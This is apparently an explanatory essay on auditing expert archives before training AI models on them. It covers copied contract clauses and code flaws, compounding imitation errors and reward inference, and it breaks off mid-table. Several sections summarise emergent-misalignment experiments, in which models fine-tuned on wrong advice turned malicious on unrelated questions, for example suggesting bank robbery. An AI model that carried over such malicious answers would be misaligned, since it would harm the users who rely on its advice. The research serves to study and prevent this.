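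CIGI's *Sovereign Bond Contract Reform* describes how an industry association published new model wording in August 2014. Leading lawyers and officials met to discuss the wording that October. Most governments then moved to the oldest version.

| Wording | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank equally (the oldest version) | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Rank equally in payment | 30.2% | 8.3% |
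| Any version, but subject to the country's own mandatory law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

After the ruling, governments that had used different wordings adopted the same one. In 12 cases they gave up the reference to their own law, which had protected them best against holdouts. If each government had chosen its original wording deliberately, those affected by the ruling would have looked for new wording with the same balance of risks, and the others would have changed nothing. Choi and colleagues conclude that the variations were mostly accidents of copying.

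Pressure from the International Monetary Fund, which favoured the oldest wording, is another possible explanation. Choi and colleagues reply that the fund wouldn't have wanted governments to give up protection, but they accept that this reply fails if the fund mainly wanted everyone to use the same clause. Two of the three researchers had organised one of the October meetings to find out why nobody was changing the clause, so they may have helped to cause the change. The long delay before the change is better evidence that lawyers were copying by habit.

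Hundreds of lawyers copied the clause without each independently deciding that it was right. An auditor who counted contracts in 2011 would have found it in almost all of them and might have called it a professional norm on that basis.

### A security flaw that developers kept copying

Code spreads in the same way, but an auditor can often check it for faults by running it. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a short piece of code that sends files to a website's visitors. It should send only files from a public folder, but a visitor can trick it into sending others. They searched 40,546 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, ran the suspicious ones in isolation, and confirmed the flaw in 1,756. The true number is higher, because 3,908 of the suspicious projects wouldn't run automatically.

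The oldest copy found of the flawed code dates from 2010. Two years later, a developer commented that it was unsafe. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone tested the code and declared it safe. In 2018 the same argument ended the same way. The tests missed the flaw because ordinary web browsers tidy up an address before sending it, which an attacker's software doesn't have to do. Meanwhile, the code spread through programming courses and a question-and-answer page with over 758,000 views, and several chatbots learned to reproduce it.

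Developers also copy whole files, usually without noting where they came from. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) traced 690,500 instances of copying in a sample of public code. Only 4.3% recorded the origin in a form that others could trace, and 2.0% recorded the version. Without that information, a project's maintainers may never learn that the original developers have fixed a flaw. One library for processing 3D scans copied a file and kept its known flaw for nearly nine years, though the source project had since repaired it.

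### What corrections can teach

Many records besides code reviews contain both an earlier version and its correction. Such a pair, called a *correction trail*, can serve as a ready-made comparison if the later version is better.

| Correction trail | Earlier version | Later version | Why the later version may not be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended clinical note | Original entry | Entry with an addition or correction | The physician has heard about a complaint, or the billing office wants more detail |
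| Contract redline | One side's draft | The draft with the other side's changes | The changes favour the other side's client |
| Reversed judgment | Trial court's decision | Appeals court's decision | The law changed in between, or the judges disagree on a policy question |
| Reverted code | New code | The old code, restored | The new code was sound but delayed a release |
| Code review | Submitted code | Code revised after comments | The reviewer is senior and prefers another style |

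Researchers have trained models on edits, though mostly on edits to AI drafts. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (*Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, 2023) used corrections to AI summaries, including summaries of medical conversations. Their method lines up the original and edited summaries, then makes the model more likely to produce the words the editor kept or added and less likely to produce the words the editor removed. It worked better than a standard method that learns only which version is better as a whole.

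Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model write a description of what a user's edits had in common and follow it in later drafts. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows little about professionals. But an auditor can read such a description, find that a law partner's corrections amount to "use shorter sentences", and decide whether a model should learn that.

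The bond contracts show how liability can affect an edit. Before October 2014, 23.8% of the governments with the "payment" wording added a warning that courts might misread the clause, and 19.1% explained how they understood it. Nearly all left the clause unchanged. According to Choi and colleagues, governments feared that rewriting it would suggest to a court that their older bonds meant something else. A model trained on these edits would learn to add a warning next to a faulty clause instead of repairing it.

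Drafters may also change a contract to help their own side. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, identify 17 kinds of aberrant wording in government bonds. Some look like deliberate changes by the government's lawyers to favour their client, while others are mistakes. Even careful revision can make a contract worse. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2021), in *Are M&A Lawyers Really Better?*, found that lawyers for private equity buyers paid more attention to contract terms than bond lawyers did, but produced contracts with more obsolete wording. Choi and colleagues suspect that these lawyers solve a problem by pasting in a clause from another contract, along with the outdated language around it. Developers should therefore judge each change separately, since one redline can fix one fault and introduce another.

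A rejected correction isn't necessarily wrong either. Akhoundali and colleagues sent full reports of the flaw to 464 projects, but only 63 fixed it. Of the 24 projects that closed a proposed repair without accepting it, two took it for spam and four wrote their own repair. Training a model to treat every closed proposal as the worse version would teach it to prefer the flaw.

Both versions must also answer the same question. If a physician orders a potassium supplement in the morning and cancels it after a blood test at noon, the morning order may have been correct given the information available then. Developers should pair the two decisions only if they add the blood test to the case, and should then treat them as examples for different situations.

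Before training on a trail of edits, an organisation can show experts a few hundred pairs of earlier and later versions without revealing which is which. If the experts prefer the later version 90% of the time, that kind of edit is a good source of comparisons. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the edits mostly reflect something other than quality.

### How to search an archive for errors

The search should begin by grouping copies, so that one decision doesn't count many times. In software, He et al. matched identical files by a digital fingerprint, merged near-duplicate changes into single events, and took the earliest surviving one as the source. Their method identified the original project correctly in 89.5% of 502 manual checks. Matching exact copies isn't enough, because developers often make superficial edits that hide where the code came from (*VulCoCo*, 2025). Contracts should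 also be grouped by source. Suppose 60 of 100 contracts contain clause A and 40 contain clause B. If 55 of the A contracts come from one template and the other 45 contracts each have a separate source, then A has 6 independent sources and B has 40.

Auditors should then compare each record with the law, guideline or building code in force on its date. An engineer who followed the 1995 code in 1995 did nothing wrong, so the design shouldn't lower the estimate of that engineer's reliability. But if the code has since changed, the design is still a bad demonstration for a model. Copied material needs both the date it was written and the date it was copied, because a clause pasted into a contract today may be twenty years old.

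Next, to find unusual sites, auditors can leave out each site in turn, fit a statistical model to the decisions at all the others, and use it to predict the decisions at the site they left out. Suppose the model predicts that a hospital will scan 120 of 400 patients with head injuries, but the hospital scanned 240. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20, so this one needs an explanation. The cause could be a local error or a difference in patients. The same method works for a firm, a period or a group of contracts from one template. It can't find errors that every site shares, such as those in testing for heart attacks. Auditors have to look for those in outcomes.

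Estimates for individual authors should be more cautious because each author may have few cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports how often 389 radiologists diagnosed a blood clot in the lung when reading scans for one. A quarter of them had rates of 4.35% or lower, and a quarter had rates of 12.5% or higher. But the median radiologist read only 3.6 of these scans a month, or about 43 a year. At that volume, chance alone would spread the middle half of yearly rates from about 7% to 14%, even if every radiologist had the same true rate of 10%.

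The usual remedy is to pull each author's rate towards the group's:

estimated rate = (author's errors + k × group rate) / (author's cases + k)

The value of k is small if authors' error rates differ a lot and large if they are similar. With k = 50 and a group error rate of 10%, an author with 1 error in 4 cases gets an estimate of 11%, while one with 50 errors in 200 cases gets 22%, although both have a raw rate of 25%. Auditors should estimate error rates separately for different kinds of decisions, because a surgeon who writes poor discharge summaries may still choose operations well.

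This calculation requires knowing which decisions were errors. When several experts have judged the same cases and nobody knows the right answers, auditors can use a method from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In its simplest form, the method treats the majority's answer as correct, measures how often each expert departs from it, and recounts the votes with more weight for experts who depart from it less often. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. Like a simple majority vote, the method fails when most of the experts share a mistake. It then rates the few who are right as unreliable, as it would have rated the developers who warned about the file-serving code.

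### When a local difference is justified

Some unusual practices are right for local conditions. A hospital may order more scans because more of its patients are seriously ill. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* attributes differences in doctors' imaging rates partly to how much their patients benefit and partly to how readily the doctors test a given patient. As a rough check, auditors can look at how often the tests find disease. If a hospital tests more patients than other hospitals do but finds disease in at least as large a share of those tested, its patients probably differ from theirs. Auditors should check low-risk and high-risk patients separately, since a good average can hide many useless tests.

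Differences in equipment can also justify different decisions. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), which studies antibiotics for urinary infections, notes that examining urine under a microscope takes equipment and training that a dipstick doesn't. A clinic without a microscope may reasonably prescribe antibiotics in cases where a better-equipped one would wait.

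In law, the right wording can depend on which courts will read it. Choi and colleagues left out bonds governed by the borrower's own law because the borrowing government can later change that law, so holdouts pose little threat. The "payment" wording is a serious risk in a bond governed by New York law but a minor one in a domestic bond.

Engineers have to suit their work to local materials, climate and machines. In cold regions, they specify concrete with tiny air bubbles so it survives freezing. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) gives an example from software, where the maintainer of a modified operating system explained that some known flaws didn't affect it. The system contained the flawed code, but the flaws mattered only on a type of processor it didn't use.

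If a local condition justifies a difference in practice, the difference should disappear where the condition is absent. If a hospital says it scans more because its patients are older, it should scan its younger patients about as often as other hospitals scan theirs. If it scans them more often too, age isn't the full explanation. When the condition does explain the difference, developers should state the condition in the training example, since the record may leave it out.

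## Training by imitation and the effect of wrong examples

An audit reduces the number of bad examples in an archive, but some will remain. A model trained to imitate the archive copies them roughly as often as they occur. In some experiments, wrong examples on one topic also made a model's answers worse on unrelated topics.

### Why imitation copies every habit

Imitation training maximises the average log-probability of the experts' text. Suppose physicians scan 70% of patients with a certain kind of head injury, and nothing in the records distinguishes the patients they scan from the ones they don't. If the model gives a scan the probability p, its average score is

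0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This comes to −0.69 when p is 0.5, −0.61 when p is 0.7 and −0.76 when p is 0.9. The score is highest when p is 0.7, where its slope, 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. A model that always ordered the scan would score much worse, because the formula heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something an expert did. The calculation is the same whether the 30% are careful or careless physicians.

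Real models only approximate these frequencies, since they also generalise from similar cases, but tests on code still show the tendency clearly. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed et al., 2023) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on one-line bugs with known fixes. Codex produced the known bug up to twice as often as the known correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, the newest of them GPT-4o, and found that 44.44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to bugs programmers had written before. Both tests used code where programmers had already made mistakes, so they don't measure the error rate on ordinary code. Today's models also program much better, though that doesn't change what the training formula rewards.

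### Small errors that compound

During training, the model predicts each token from text that an expert wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Suppose it is drafting a discharge summary and wrongly writes that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The closest records it has learned from describe patients who do take warfarin, so it goes on to add a schedule of blood tests, a warning about diet and advice to avoid a common painkiller, all consistent with what it has already written but wrong for this patient.

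If a model departs from what the experts would do in 1 of every 1,000 steps and recovers at once, a 100-step document contains 0.1 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first departure is wrong, and the average rises to about 5. For H steps and a departure probability of ε per step, the average is εH with immediate recovery and about εH²/2 with none, so without recovery a document twice as long has about four times as many wrong steps.

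*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that imitation can avoid this quadratic growth, which researchers had long thought unavoidable in the worst case. With the logarithmic loss used to train language models, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total at stake stays fixed as the task gets longer, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that it can reproduce the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) dropped the last assumption. It showed that when no setting of the model's parameters matches the expert, training on next-token prediction can leave the model further from the best achievable result as the text gets longer. Professional records usually fall under this case, because the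 expert knew things the model never sees.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors compound in a task that requires no expertise. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

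To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with wrong ones at a chosen rate. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowers accuracy. It fell further when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written count that went up by one each turn stayed correct where the running total had failed.

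A model can use reasoning to redo a sum, but it can't work out whether a patient takes warfarin unless someone supplies the medication list. For errors like that, experts can continue a draft correctly from the point where the model went wrong, which gives the model examples of recovery. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such help has no general advantage over ordinary demonstrations, though they expect it to be useful in practice. Writing these corrections also takes expert time, which training on existing records was supposed to save.

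### Facts the expert had and the model lacks

A radiologist compares today's chest X-ray with last month's and writes that the heart is larger than before. The training example pairs this report with today's image alone. The model then goes wrong in three steps:

1. In training, it learns that reports on images like this one often contain a comparison, although nothing in the image supports it.
2. In use, it writes "larger than before" about as often as radiologists did, including for patients who have never had an X-ray.
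3. It continues as if the comparison were true, because in the records the next sentence came from someone who had seen the change. It may go on to report worsening heart failure.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the term self-delusion for a model treating its own output as evidence about the world. In its example, a model generates the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats that sentence as evidence about the menu. A radiologist's statement about an earlier image is evidence that the image exists, because the radiologist looked at it. The model's own statement about an earlier image isn't evidence of anything, but the model learned to continue both statements in the same way.

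The problem is common in radiology. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) suspected that comparisons in the training reports were causing their model to invent earlier scans, so they deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar". The model trained on the remaining text referred to earlier reports less often than one trained on the full text, and was slightly better at recognising diseases in the images.

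Deleting sentences by keyword to remove references to earlier exams misses phrases such as "cardiac size is unchanged" and discards any useful findings in the deleted sentences. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) instead used a language model to rewrite the reports. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) turned this into a rule that would suit other records. GPT-4 labelled each line by whether none, part or all of it depended on an earlier exam. It kept the lines that did not depend on one, rewrote those that partly did and removed those that entirely did.

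Doctors' discharge instructions have the same gap. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students read 100 doctor-written summaries and marked every statement that the hospital-course notes didn't support. Most of these statements came from doctors knowing more than the notes contained, not from mistakes. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on either the 100 original summaries or cleaned versions, and gave GPT-4 five examples of each kind in its prompt.

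| Model and examples | Unsupported statements per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning reduced the unsupported statements without losing more key facts. The comparison covers only 20 test cases, and the counts varied a lot between them, so the true effect could be much smaller. The last row shows that GPT-4 did better with no examples than with the doctors' original ones, which matters to anyone with a strong model and an uncleaned archive.

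Sometimes the missing fact is general knowledge rather than a detail of the case, as when a pharmacist's notes assume familiarity with a rare drug. *PRISM* (2026) summarises evidence that training a model to imitate answers beyond what it reliably knows teaches it to assert things confidently in general. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a further explanation, that learning new facts makes the model forget old ones. It tests this by training a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, then asking it about known facts left out of the training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes training only on claims that the original model can support.

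That last approach would remove much of the specialist knowledge that makes an archive valuable. A hospital can keep this knowledge by including the drug's data sheet in the model's input during both training and use, so that the model learns to apply the sheet without having to memorise it. Where the experts' information cannot be recovered, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training in two stages. The model first learns the general structure of the work from the large, incomplete archive. It then trains on a smaller set of decisions that fit the information it will have in use, which removes the delusion with much less effort than collecting a whole archive of such decisions.

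### When a model can beat its teachers

Experts who make different mistakes can correct each other. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. A model trained on all three can benefit from this majority, but only if it favors the most common answer instead of giving each answer as often as the experts did.

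A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model which reproduces the average behaviour of its teachers can't beat the best of them when all the teachers face the same cases, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can beat the best teacher, because choosing the most probable answer works like a majority vote.

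Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, training each model on public games by players below a maximum rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. The researchers suggest that better players vary less in their moves, so there were fewer independent errors to cancel.

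Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

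Professionals rarely err at random, though. Suppose all three experts learned the same wrong rule, which covers 20% of cases, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is then right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right in only 76.6% of cases, and adding more experts cannot raise this above 80%. When most experts are wrong, a low temperature makes the model err more often. In the diabetes records that Peters describes, where about three in four patients had too few tests, a model that matched these frequencies would still recommend enough testing about a quarter of the time, but at a temperature near 0 it might never do so.

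A model that picks the most probable token at each step can miss the majority decision when experts word that decision differently. If 40% of physicians write "admit", 30% write "discharge" and 30% write "send home", the most probable opening is "admit", although 60% would send the patient home. Generating many full answers and counting how many reach each decision avoids this.

Abreu and colleagues found that even when experts share misconceptions, a model can outperform all of them if they write mostly about what they know, because correct statements then outnumber wrong ones on each topic. A law firm's tax opinions may meet this condition if tax lawyers write nearly all of them, but ward notes don't, because interns write about every patient, whatever the specialty.

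### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

A wrong example teaches the model a specific error, but it can also change the model's answers on other topics. In 2025, researchers discovered that training models on wrong answers about a narrow topic made them give malicious answers on unrelated ones, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the tests most relevant to professional work. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

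Wang and colleagues then trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 questions, on topics from hangover cures to what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong advice from any of the fields produced misaligned answers, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

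"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to answer as that character, even on other questions. The paper also reports a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable people. Amplifying this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the models trained on bad advice reduced them.

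*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar structure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any bad training. Blocking that structure during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so this method is unlikely to separate the useful parts of a flawed archive from the harmful ones.

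### How much wrong data a model tolerates

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The internal pattern became more active at 5%, well below the share at which misalignment showed up on the test questions.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, studied the same question in code, finance, health and law. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct, and had another model judge the answers to 100 new questions in each field. Performance recovered quickly as the share of correct examples rose, and was fairly reliable once at least 50% were correct. In finance, health and law, misaligned answers became noticeable only when more than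 75% of the examples were wrong, and in code they hardly appeared.

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about what happens when 10% to 25% of the training data is wrong, the range that matters most for real archives. In the abstract, they say that this much wrong data badly damages performance in the field but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect on both insignificant, and in the conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in both. Their "100% correct" data point, which scored 96% to 100%, is the original GPT-4o with no extra training, and part of its advantage could come from that. To isolate the effect of wrong examples, they would have needed a model trained on 6,000 correct ones.

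The two experiments used the same base model and the same number of examples but got different results on whether 25% wrong health advice is enough to cause misalignment, so they don't establish a safe percentage of wrong examples. An organisation has to measure the effect on its own model and records.

### Answers the model disbelieves

The share of wrong answers may matter less than whether the model recognises them as wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) made wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. None of the answers was harmful in itself. When trained on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time. When trained on the most extreme, it did so over 60% of the time.

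In all four subjects, the model became more misaligned when it had rated the answers as less likely to be true before training. After training, it gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the true answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict between the answers the model gives and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

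The five levels can't prove this, because the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd. A second experiment, which comes closer, taught the model false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. One set of answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood without ever admitting it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The training examples included neither the instructions nor the story. The answers based on the story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and models that had come to believe the falsehood were the least misaligned. The two sets also differed in wording, so belief may not be the whole explanation.

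OpenAI's finding that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones seems to conflict with this. But the model may easily recognize errors that a reader would miss, and GPT-4o had written the subtle errors itself on request. OpenAI's graders also excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers, so the harm from obvious errors may have been undercounted.

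Ordinary safety filters do little to catch these examples. Two text-based filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-event set, although they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that examined the model's internal response could detect falsehood but could not identify which version would do more harm.

The finding also raises a possible problem with correct professional records. If a guideline changed after the model's original training, a record that follows the new guideline contradicts what the model learned. Nobody has tested whether training on such records causes the same harm. As a precaution, developers can include the new guideline and the evidence for it in the training example, so that the model can learn the reason for the change.

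### Tracing harm to individual examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried to find which training examples cause misalignment. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Their method scores each example's influence by how closely that direction matches the one that makes misaligned answers more likely. They used OpenAI's sets of wrong career, car and educational advice, mostly on the open model OLMo 3 7B, and checked the scores by removing examples and retraining.

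| Examples removed from the career set | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety filter rated most harmful | no significant change |

The scores measure something real, since removing different fifths of the same bad data moved the result in opposite directions. But they are disappointing as a way to clean the data, because the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after the worst fifth was removed. Training on only 5% of the examples, even chosen at random, produced about the same rate of misaligned answers as training on the full set.

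The scores also transferred poorly between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. A hospital that changes its base model would have to calculate the scores again. It would also need examples of the misbehaviour it wants to prevent, because the method works backwards from known bad answers.

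### What carries over to real records

Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong. A real archive contains mostly competent work, and its errors come from people who were trying to get it right. Wang and colleagues ran one test with human mistakes, training GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 1,876 faulty answers to general questions.

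Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these were usually also confused, and models trained on *good* human answers gave almost as many. After the researchers excluded training runs that made the model noticeably incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The malicious-character pattern hardly appeared. Slightly rewriting the human answers in GPT-4o's own style reduced both the confusion and the misalignment, so unfamiliar writing probably caused much of both. These results are the best evidence that sincere errors don't turn a model malicious. However, Wang and colleagues say they can't rule out that such errors do, and none of the three datasets contained clinical notes or contracts.

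Evidence is mixed on whether the apparent intent behind wrong examples changes their effect. Nadaf recounts that in the original 2025 experiment, by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code mostly stopped causing broad misalignment when the prompts presented the code as material for a security course. But in Nadaf's own experiments, models trained on the course version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain version.

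The format of training examples can also greatly change the amount of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found this by rewriting the prompts in several bad datasets, including medical advice and code, without changing their content. Developers often turn notes into questions and answers before training, which makes the notes look more like the advice datasets in these experiments. Results from the original format may therefore not hold for the converted one.

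Developers should worry most about records with consistent and deliberate faults. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts misalignment from the training data. Its criteria include whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional or more like random noise. By that standard, a mistyped dose is a small risk. Hundreds of notes that list examinations nobody performed, in a form that supports a higher bill, are closer to the experimental data. Nobody has trained a model on such notes to find out whether it becomes dishonest elsewhere. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad advice spread across four subjects did more harm than the sum of the separate effects, so faults in several departments' records may be worse than the same number in one.

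Even without this broad harm, a model trained on wrong examples can still cause ordinary harm by repeating the errors in them. Tests for malice would not detect a model that politely recommends an obsolete treatment.

### How to filter, weight and mix the data

Developers should first measure how the model performs without training on the records. The original GPT-4o outperformed nearly all of Ouyang and colleagues' trained versions, and there is no reason to use a trained model that can't outperform the original on the organisation's own cases.

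Developers next need to match each example's input to what the expert knew. They can check whether the input supports each statement in the expert's text. If it doesn't, they should add the missing document, rewrite the statement or remove it, in that order of preference. If they use a model for the rewriting, they need to check a sample against the originals, because a model can invent facts as easily as remove them.

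Developers can remove a faulty passage from the *target*, the text the model is trained to produce, and still keep it in the input. For example, they can let the model read a mistaken note from the previous week, as it will have to in use, but train it only on the correct response. If reading the passage would mislead the model about what the physician knew, they should delete it from the input too.

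Filtering works best when the errors are identifiable. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of these and 5% of the good ones. The remaining 8,750 records include 200 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. Developers should check which good records the filter removed, because if they are mostly unusual cases, the model will perform worst on the cases where the original experts were most needed.

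Weighting suits records that are doubtful but still useful. The training formula becomes the average of w × log π(a|s), where w is the weight of each record. If 70 records follow a professional norm and 30 follow a local error, giving the 30 a weight of one-third reduces the error's share from 30% to 10/80, or 12.5%. If 80 of the 100 records contain the error, the same weight reduces its share only to 57%, and sampling at a low temperature will raise that to nearly 100%. Moderate weighting is therefore not enough when most of the archive shares an error, and the wrong records need to be removed or new examples added.

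Before training a model on the records, developers can ask it the same questions the experts answered and flag for review the cases where it gives the expert's answer a very low probability. Experts then decide whether each flagged answer is an error, a justified local practice or a newer standard that the model hasn't learned. This check won't find mistakes that the model shares with the experts.

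When training data is mixed, its order matters. Wang and colleagues advise checking the data near the end of training most carefully. They took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. The final examples should therefore come from the same kind of work as the errors.

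Ending training with a small set of good examples can also hide a problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments in which later training on harmless data removed misalignment in answers to general test questions but not to questions resembling the original bad data. After any such repair, developers should test the model on cases that resemble the faulty records. If a specific fault remains after these steps, influence scores are worth calculating, provided that developers use the same model they plan to release and retrain several times to confirm that removing the identified examples helps.

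## Inferring a reward from the records

Imitation training shows a model only what experts wrote, so it never directly corrects what the model writes on its own. Methods that infer a reward correct the model's own answers by having it do the same tasks as the experts, learning a score that is higher for the experts' answers than for the model's, and training the model to write answers that score higher. No expert has to judge an answer, but the quality of the records limits the quality of the score.

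### How a critic becomes a reward

Most of these methods use a *critic*, a model that learns to tell expert answers from the trained model's answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of tasks for which the archive holds expert answers.
2. The critic learns to tell the two sets of answers apart.
3. The model trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for answers that the critic takes for an expert's.
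4. The model writes new answers and the cycle starts again, because the critic's old clues may no longer work.

In symbols, D(y) is the critic's probability that an expert wrote the answer y. The critic's training maximises

(average of log D(y) over expert answers) + (average of log(1 − D(y)) over the model's answers)

A common choice of reward is log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)). As Sun and van der Schaar explain, a perfect critic would give D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)), where p(y) is the probability that an expert writes y and π(y) is the probability that the model does. The reward then equals log(p(y) / π(y)), which is positive for answers that experts give more often than the model does and negative for answers they give less often.

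If physicians scan 70% of patients with a certain kind of head injury and a model scans 50% of them, the reward is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for a scan and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for no scan. A model trained on this reward alone would scan all of these patients, because a scan always scores higher.

Developers prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives the formula for the trained model, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model ends up scanning 70% of the patients, as the physicians do, but with β = 0.5 it scans 84%. Repeating the cycle corrects the overshoot, because when the model scans too often, the critic starts to reward leaving the scan out.

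When everything works, then, the model learns the same 70% that it would have learned by imitation, whether or not the scans helped anyone. Inferring a reward may still have advantages over imitation. The model practises on its own text, so it can learn to avoid mistakes that no expert made, and developers get a score that they can apply to new answers.

### Copying every habit or the most typical one

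If a model could reproduce the experts exactly, imitation and training on the critic's reward would give the same result. Real models can't, so the two methods make different trade-offs. Imitation pushes the model to cover everything the experts did, even if it also produces some answers that no expert would give. The critic's reward penalises those answers, so the model tends to stick to what experts most typically do.

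Suppose that for a certain knee injury, 70% of surgeons' notes recommend an operation, 29% recommend physiotherapy, and 1% contain a muddled plan that mixes the two. A limited model can produce only the two compromises below.

| | Operation | Physiotherapy | Muddled plan | Gap as imitation measures it | Gap as the critic's reward measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
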